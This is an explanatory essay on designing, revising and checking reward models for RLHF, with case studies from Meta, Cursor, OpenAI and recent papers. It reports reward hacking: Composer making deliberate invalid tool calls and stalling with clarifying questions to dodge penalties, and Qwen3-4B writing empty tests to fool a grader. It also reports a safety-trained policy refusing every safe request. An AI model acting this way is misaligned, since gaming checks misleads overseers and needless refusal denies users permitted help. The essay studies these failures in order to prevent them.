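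The reward model's average score predicted changes in real Love Reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier chatbot versions, none of which were trained on this reward. When Meta trained on the score, Love Reactions increased. But Love Reactions measure only part of what makes an answer good, and predicting them more accurately wouldn't have changed that.

This is better evidence than the GPT-4o case that the weight on user feedback changes behaviour, because only that weight differed between the versions. It still doesn't show the effective weights, because Han and colleagues don't report how widely the scores varied. They also applied each reward to its own set of prompts instead of adding all three scores for every answer.

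Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on users' reactions and may release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports two failures. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

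Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses that included edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward. This resembles the abstention trap, in which a model avoids penalties by never attempting an answer.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in production, because real users with work to do are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This is plausible for code that has to run, but less convincing for conversation, where GPT-4o's test users approved of the behaviour that caused the problem.

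### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower change. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common, though the words were mostly harmless in any single answer. With GPT-5.4, the company noticed a larger rise and looked for the cause.

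At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average number of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with this personality as without it. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness, which could explain part of the difference without any reward.

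To test the rewards, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Using the same task matters because a fantasy story, for example, is likely to have both goblins and playful writing. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

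That percentage is a share of datasets, not answers, and it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring the creature words in 16. If the reward had no connection with those words and the datasets were independent, a result at least that high would occur about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI compared several rewards, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the reward it found was for the personality in which the goblins were concentrated.

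The comparison doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, because answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout, and OpenAI doesn't report deleting the word and rescoring the answers. This distinction matters less for training, because an update makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that merely accompany the quality the reward was meant to encourage.

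Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a covariance formula to forecast the effects of reward edits. In this formula, the push towards a word depends on how common the word already is. If answers with the word score 0.5 points higher, the covariance is 0.005 when 1% of answers contain it and 0.08 when 20% do, so the push becomes 16 times stronger with no change in the reward. This could help explain why the habit was easy to miss at first, without assuming a threshold.

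### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. To see whether the habit spread, it tracked creature words during training with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. For example, they might rise from 2% to 4% with the instructions and from 0.1% to 0.2% without them.

The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on prompts where the reward doesn't apply. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can also make it more likely in others. The parallel rise is good evidence that this happened, but some other part of the training could have raised both rates. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have provided stronger evidence.

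Creature words could also spread through reused answers, because developers often train later models to imitate answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it used to train GPT-5.5 this way. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

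OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for relevant mentions. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) notes that Wired reported the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation. All the figures on the reward, though, come from OpenAI.

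Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 after the personality was removed, but users had also lost the instructions that encouraged playful language, so the drop doesn't test the reward's role. A better test would be a model trained from the start without the reward or the reused answers. OpenAI writes that it had given "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors, but doesn't say how much higher they were or how much weight the reward had in the total. A small difference that persists over a long run could have the same effect as a large one. As with GPT-4o, the account doesn't establish that the reward was on the wrong scale or that the best policy jumped.

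### An independent test of spreading

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) was prompted partly by the goblins and examines when a habit learned under one set of instructions also appears under others. The researchers trained two small open models to imitate answers containing "Goblin", always with the same instructions, and then tested them with different instructions.

When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the habit of mentioning goblins spread widely. The model mentioned them in 60% of answers under that instruction and 51% under others. When it was trained with a "Playful Mentor" instruction resembling OpenAI's Nerdy one, the habit appeared mostly under that instruction, and the difference was 62 percentage points. In general, habits spread further when the training instructions left the model's internal state close to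 its default.

This complicates OpenAI's explanation, because a distinctive personality should have contained the habit fairly well. The reused answers may partly explain why it spread anyway. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblins without special instructions before training it on them under a particular set, the average difference shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's reused examples could have had the same effect as that earlier training if they had lost their Nerdy instructions, but the company doesn't say whether they had. The goblin experiments also used imitation, so they don't show how far a reward would have spread the habit.

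In a separate experiment that did use reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, using a grader that the model could fool by writing its own empty test. The trained model cheated in 50% of its answers under the training instructions and in 42% to 55% under three other sets of instructions, including one that forbade cheating.

They then added a KL penalty that applied only to answers written without special instructions, to keep the model's default behaviour close to the original. Cheating fell to at most 0.2% under all four sets of instructions, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty under the training instructions also removed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

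## How to revise a reward without upsetting its balance

Developers often change production rewards by collecting new comparisons, fixing a fault in a reward model or adding a rule. Any of these changes can alter the spread of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a team finds that its reward model overrates long, padded answers, so it collects new comparisons and trains a replacement. Before doing any reinforcement learning, the team can learn much of what has changed by scoring existing answers with both models, which takes very little compute compared with a training run.

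### Comparing the old and new scores

The team needs a fixed set of prompts with several answers to each, mostly written by the policy it is about to train. Both reward models score every answer. These invented scores are for one prompt:

| Answer | Old score | New score | New score × 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but padded | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Correct and short | 0.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Vague | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
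| Wrong | −1.6 | −4.0 | −1.6 |

The models order five of the six pairs the same way and differ only on the pair the team wanted to reverse. On a full set, people can read a sample of the reversed pairs to check for side effects, which are reversals unrelated to padding.

The spread of a reward model's scores matters only among answers to the same prompt, because each prompt's baseline score is arbitrary. Suppose a new reward model raises the standard deviation over all answers from 1.2 to 3.0, but the standard deviation within prompts is 1.0 under both the old model and the new one. The increase then comes entirely from the baselines, and dividing the new scores by 2.5 to compensate would make the differences between answers to the same prompt 2.5 times too small.

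Extreme scores need a separate check because training moves the policy towards the highest scores it can reach. The team can read the answers that each reward model scores highest and add deliberately bad answers to the set, such as garbled strings and repeated paragraphs.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) give a method for comparing reward models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They first shift and scale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that two models that differ only in zero point and scale count as equal. They then measure the distance between the two score distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which picks up differences in the tails that an average would miss.

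This statistic does not depend on which answer received which score. In the table, the old scores and the rescaled new scores are the same four numbers, so their distributions are identical even though the best answer has changed. Standardising also hides the change in spread, so the team has to record that change first.

### Matching the spread

If the standard deviation within prompts rises from 1.2 to 3.0 across the whole set, multiplying the new scores by 0.4 (1.2/3.0) restores the old spread. Without this correction, a β of 0.05 would have the same effect as a β of 0.02 did before the revision.

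Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives the four answers to the prompt in the table equally often. With the old scores, the best policy gives the padded answer 68% of the time. With the raw new scores, it gives the short answer 95% of the time, and its divergence from the reference model rises from 0.48 to 1.16. With the rescaled scores, the team still gets the reversal it wanted, with the short answer given 68% of the time, but the divergence stays at 0.48. At a lower β, the pattern is the same but the gaps are smaller.

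Raising β from 0.05 to 0.125 would give the same optimal policy, but rescaling the scores also keeps the update size and the critic's units unchanged.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the coefficient of the KL penalty has to suit the reward. Human raters scored the model poorly at coefficients of 0 and 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. If the reward scores became 2.5 times as spread out, a coefficient of 0.02 would have the same effect as 0.008 on the old scores, which is below that range.

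Developers have standardised reward models in similar ways for years. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI shifted each reward model's scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero, which made runs slightly easier to compare. It chose the KL coefficient case by case to reach a divergence that seemed reasonable, rather than scaling the scores to a fixed spread.

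Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) use the closest match to this procedure in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Before training, they ran the initial policy on all the training prompts to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores, then used these to normalise the rewards throughout training. They did this to keep the rewards comparable for analysis. They also standardised the advantages in each batch, which already cancels most effects of multiplying the rewards by a constant.

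None of these projects compared a policy trained on rescaled scores with one trained on unscaled scores from the same revision. The argument for multiplying by 0.4 therefore relies on the formula for the best policy, which is exact once training has converged but only a guide for a run that stops early.

Under GRPO with a single reward, the multiplication has no effect because group normalisation cancels the scale. It does matter when GRPO normalises a sum of several rewards. A replacement reward with 2.5 times the spread of the original has 2.5 times the effective weight in that sum, which reduces the influence of every other reward. Normalising each reward separately removes this effect, but has the drawbacks already described.

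Multiplying rewards by a positive number can't correct a wrong ranking, and it leaves bad extremes just as extreme relative to the other scores. It can make matters worse if a few extreme scores caused the rise in the standard deviation. Suppose 99% of answers keep their old spread of 1.2, but the other 1% now score about 28 points higher than the rest. The overall standard deviation rises to 3.0. Multiplying by 0.4 still leaves those few answers 11 points ahead, and it shrinks the useful differences among the rest by more than half. A measure that ignores the tails, such as the range of the middle half of the scores, would show that the ordinary spread had not changed. In this case, the reward model needs fixing, or the team could cap its scores.

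### Adding rules to an existing reward

A team can sometimes leave the reward model alone and add a second reward that corrects it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a reward for following a safety policy. OpenAI later moved from refusal training to safe-completions for GPT-5.

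They broke the policy into propositions, which are simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "uses judgemental language". A large language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then rank the combinations. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief apology with a refusal is ideal, a refusal with a lecture is worse, and an answer with the forbidden content is worst. The total reward is

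$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the probability of a proposition, or of a whole class of answer such as "ideal", and $w_i$ is its weight.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to synthetic data. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers of different quality, and the rules put them in order. The fitting minimises the average of

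$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

over pairs of these answers. The loss on a pair is zero once the better answer leads by 1 point in the total. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 3.0 and a good refusal 0.5. The rules then have to favour the refusal by 3.5 points. If the helpfulness model already preferred the refusal by 1 point, they would not have to add anything.

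The rules don't outweigh helpfulness because the loss gives no credit for a lead beyond 1 point and the fitting penalises large weights. Mu and colleagues used the heaviest penalty that did not increase ranking errors on held-out prompts. When two answers satisfy the same propositions equally well, they get the same rule-based reward, so only the helpfulness model's score separates them.

The weights work only with the reward model they were fitted to. If a new helpfulness model's scores had 2.5 times the spread, the harmful answer's lead of 2.5 points would become 6.25. The old rules would still subtract only 3.5 points, so the harmful answer would win by 2.75. Refitting the weights fixes this and takes a few minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts for each type of response were enough for a low error rate.

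Before any reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues plotted the total reward of each answer minus that of the ideal answer to the same prompt, which removes the arbitrary baselines. For requests that the model should refuse, the helpfulness scores of ideal refusals, bad refusals and forbidden content overlapped. Adding the rules separated the three groups in the right order. The team also counted how often a worse answer outscored the ideal one.

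An earlier reward model trained on human safety labels shows why such a check is worthwhile. The first policy trained on it refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the safe prompts in the reward model's training data included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the model had learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up just 1% of its comparisons. Mu and colleagues discovered the problem only after training the policy, and corrected the data by hand before using it as their baseline.

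Changing a rule is much quicker than collecting comparisons again. If OpenAI decided that refusals should no longer apologise, it could change the ranking, update the synthetic answers and refit the weights without any new human comparisons. Adding a new proposition takes more work because someone has to check that the grading model judges it correctly. The original propositions required 518 hand-labelled answers.

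Members of the research team compared the largest policies without knowing which model had written which answer:

| Safety training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The policy with rules has only a small lead over the policy with no safety training in this test, which had just 70 requests that called for a refusal. The lead is much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real users. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier not used in the training, rated 95% of its answers safe, compared with 86% for the policy with no safety training. Part of the gain came from also training the policy with rules to imitate the ideal synthetic answers. Scores on general ability tests barely changed.

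Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for forbidden content, and then multiplied those weights by ten. These results are for a smaller policy:

| Rule-based reward | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
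| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

Making the rules ten times stronger slightly increased both safety and needless refusals, but it greatly changed the style of refusals. This is probably because the smaller weights put ideal and merely acceptable refusals only two thirds of a point apart, less than the differences between the helpfulness model's scores for different refusals. The fitted weights gave the best balance, though they differ from the hand-set ones in their proportions as well as their size. (The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings of the first two columns for these runs, so the order here follows its text.)

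The main running cost is the grading model, which has to judge more than a dozen propositions for each answer to a safety prompt. A grader about the size of GPT-4 was 94% accurate on the hand-labelled set, while the next size down was 75% accurate. The method suits behaviour that people can describe in clear rules, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to something like the quality of an essay.

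### Correcting a reward model with targeted data

When a reward model is flawed in a way that no simple rule describes, developers can look for answers it scores wrongly and train it on those. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) call their version of this method REFORM in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*. To find good answers that score too low, they take a policy trained on human preferences and consider its five most likely next tokens at each step. They favour tokens that lower the reward model's score while keeping the text readable. To find bad answers that score too high, they use a policy trained on flipped preferences and favour tokens that raise the score.

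They apply this search only to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work suggests have the most influence on what the reward model learns. If a variant of the preferred answer scores below the rejected answer, or a variant of the rejected answer scores above the preferred one, they add the correctly labelled pair to the data. They then train a new reward model on the old and new pairs.

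Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two safety datasets with reward models based on Mistral 7B. They altered test answers by adding padding, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or capitalising them. On average, the corrected models lost less accuracy than the originals, although they did slightly worse with capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the falls were only three and nine pairs and could easily be due to chance.

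Training the existing reward model on only the new pairs takes less compute, but accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely above chance. Adding a penalty for changing the network's internal state raised it only to 52.3%. A team that corrects a reward model should therefore expect to retrain it fully.

The corrected reward model also gave fewer very low scores to rejected answers. Pathmanathan and Huang see this as an improvement, because many of those answers had been marked down for irrelevant features. But the correction also changes the distribution of scores, so the team has to measure the spread again afterward.

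Tamber and colleagues add a penalty to the reward model's loss whenever a corrupted copy of an answer outscores the original. The corruptions include typing errors, swapped words and unrelated sentences. In their attacks, they edited rejected answers for up to 512 rounds to try to raise each one's score above the preferred answer's. Typing errors succeeded for 93% of answers with the ordinary reward model and 63% with the one trained with the penalty. Word swaps proposed by another language model still succeeded 97% of the time.

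Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with each reward model. At β = 0.01, an automatic judge preferred the policy trained with the hardened reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 42.6%, a small but statistically significant difference. The preferred policy also stayed closer to the reference model. A smaller reward scale doesn't explain this, because they had put both reward models on the same scale.

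### Finding out what else changed

A new reward model may be more accurate overall than the one it replaces and still do worse on many individual pairs. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two small public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. One was trained on general tasks such as summarising, and the other was also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Both models scored all 160,800 pairs in the Anthropic dataset.

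| Agreement with the human choice | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 48% | 86% |
| Only the later model agrees | 26% | 74% |
| Only the earlier model agrees | 8% | 47% |
| Neither model agrees | 18% | 34% |

Agreement with the human choices rose from 57% to 74%, but the earlier and later models ordered about a third of all pairs differently. On 8% of all pairs, the earlier model agreed with the human choice and the later one did not. Not all of these reversals are errors. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on fewer than half of them, and Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous or noisy labels.

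They also measured which features each model rewarded. GPT-4 Turbo marked every answer for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each one added to the reward when the others stayed the same. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09, as the designers would have wanted, but eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, a side effect that an accuracy figure would not reveal.

Coefficients like these are in each model's own units, so a change in scale alone could make every feature seem to matter more or less. Scale can't explain much here, because the two models' scores covered similar ranges, 14.0 points for the earlier model and 14.7 for the later one. In the running example, the team should match the spread of the scores before comparing coefficients, because otherwise every feature would seem to matter 2.5 times as much.

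The method requires no retraining, and most of the work is labelling the answers. Revel and colleagues tested the later model on data it had trained on, so the 74% figure is probably higher than it would be on new data. A regression also can't prove that a feature caused a higher score, but rewriting an answer to change only that feature would test this directly. When Revel and colleagues rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the reward model's preferences matched the human choices less often.

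### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Even a carefully checked reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to a shift in the data. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly will fit them best on the kinds of answers in its training set. Once the policy writes different answers, that fit is no longer the best one, and more comparisons of the old answers won't correct it.

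Many developers therefore repeat the whole process: they collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf and colleagues tested the main choices over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and most of their reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters compared answers in place of human judges. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and most results are averages over eight runs.

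Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all the rounds, did somewhat worse. The fixed-size sample beat the latest comparisons only slightly, so pooling probably helped mainly because it gave the reward model four times as much data by the last round. After a single round, the policy's true score became negative once its KL divergence passed about 200, whereas after four rounds it was still positive at that divergence, however the data were combined.

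Pooling comparisons from all rounds needs no extra labels, but the reward model trains on more data each round. With 1,000 new prompts per round, four rounds of pooled training use 10,000 prompts' worth of comparisons, compared with 4,000 when each model trains only on the newest. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also supports keeping older data. Its reward model got slightly worse when trained only on comparisons between the new policy and the previous one, though the policy was affected less. The paper suggests that the older data prevents forgetting.

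When the reward models were small, averaging the scores or parameters of all the models so far was no better than using the newest one. Averaging scores helped more with reward models of 160 million parameters and nearly matched pooling by the fourth round, but it requires running every old model during training. The scores also need a common scale before averaging, or the models with the widest spread of scores will have the most influence.

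Restarting the policy each round from the original imitation model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement but could not rescue some badly damaged runs. A full restart discards useful learning along with bad behavior, so it may lose too much when a large model has improved over many rounds.

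Continuing training also weakens the KL penalty if the developer makes each round's starting policy the new reference. By the formula for the best policy, one round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Four rounds on the same reward make that factor proportional to $e^{4r/\beta}$, so four rounds at β = 0.05 allow as much movement as one round at β = 0.0125. Keeping the original reference model prevents this.

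Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Further rounds are also not guaranteed to produce a stable reward model. Wolf and colleagues consider a known theorem that repeated retraining converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. They point out that this condition generally fails. The policy jumps that Xu analysed are examples of this failure.

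Retraining the reward model on the policy's answers also lets the policy influence its own future reward. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) addresses this with a penalty based on how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to that retraining.

### Checks during training

Once the new reward has passed these comparisons, the team still has to test what a policy learns from it. If several changes are ready, the simplest way to find the cause of a problem is to add them one at a time. Testing three changes separately and then together takes four training runs, plus a control with the old reward. Testing every combination takes eight runs, including the control, and ten changes would take 1,024. The combined run is essential because changes that look beneficial separately can cause trouble together, as OpenAI's GPT-4o changes did. If the combined run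 fails, runs that leave out one change at a time show which one matters most.

A team can also phase in the new reward by raising its weight $a$ from 0 to 1 in

$$(1-a)\,r_{\text{old}} + a\,(0.4\,r_{\text{new}}).$$

In the example, the padded and short answers tie when the weight $a$ is 0.5. With β = 0.05, the best policy gives the padded answer 99% of the time at a weight of 0.4 and the short answer 99% of the time at 0.6. Phasing in the reward therefore doesn't prevent a sudden switch, and the final optimum is the same as with an immediate change. But phasing it in lets the team stop at an intermediate weight and gives a critic time to adjust.

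This argument for phasing is a derivation, but Meta's experiment with Love Reactions somewhat supports testing small weights, since a first step at a weight of 0.1 would have revealed most of the rise in goodbyes. Phasing requires a longer run and an evaluation at each weight. It offers less protection under GRPO, because the size of $a$ cancels in any group whose answers all have the same old score.

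The team should compare policies at equal KL divergence as well as after equal numbers of steps. A reward with a larger spread moves the policy faster, so that reward may look worse after 500 steps only because the policy has moved further. Wolf and colleagues plotted true score against divergence for this reason, and Tamber and colleagues tracked the average reward and the divergence per token at two values of β.

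Most training software already computes the divergence, so recording it takes almost no extra time. Measuring behaviour takes longer. Wolf and colleagues tested 2,000 prompts every 300 steps, and scoring the results with their large reward model took about 18 hours, half as long as the four rounds of training. But divergence can't identify what has changed. A new verbal habit in 1% of answers may hardly affect the average divergence, even if users would notice it.

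The team can catch such side effects by testing on prompts where the new reward should have no effect. It can test the reward model first, which takes very little compute. On prompts where padding isn't an issue, the rescaled gaps between answers should be about the same as before. The policy needs its own test, because a habit can spread to prompts where the reward never applied, as creature words did in OpenAI's models. Rare habits take many answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a phrase has risen from 1% of answers to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 2,300 answers from each policy.

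Some changes on these prompts will be unrelated to the revision, because any further training changes the policy. A control run that continues with the old reward for the same number of steps shows how much change to expect without the revision, but it doubles the training compute.
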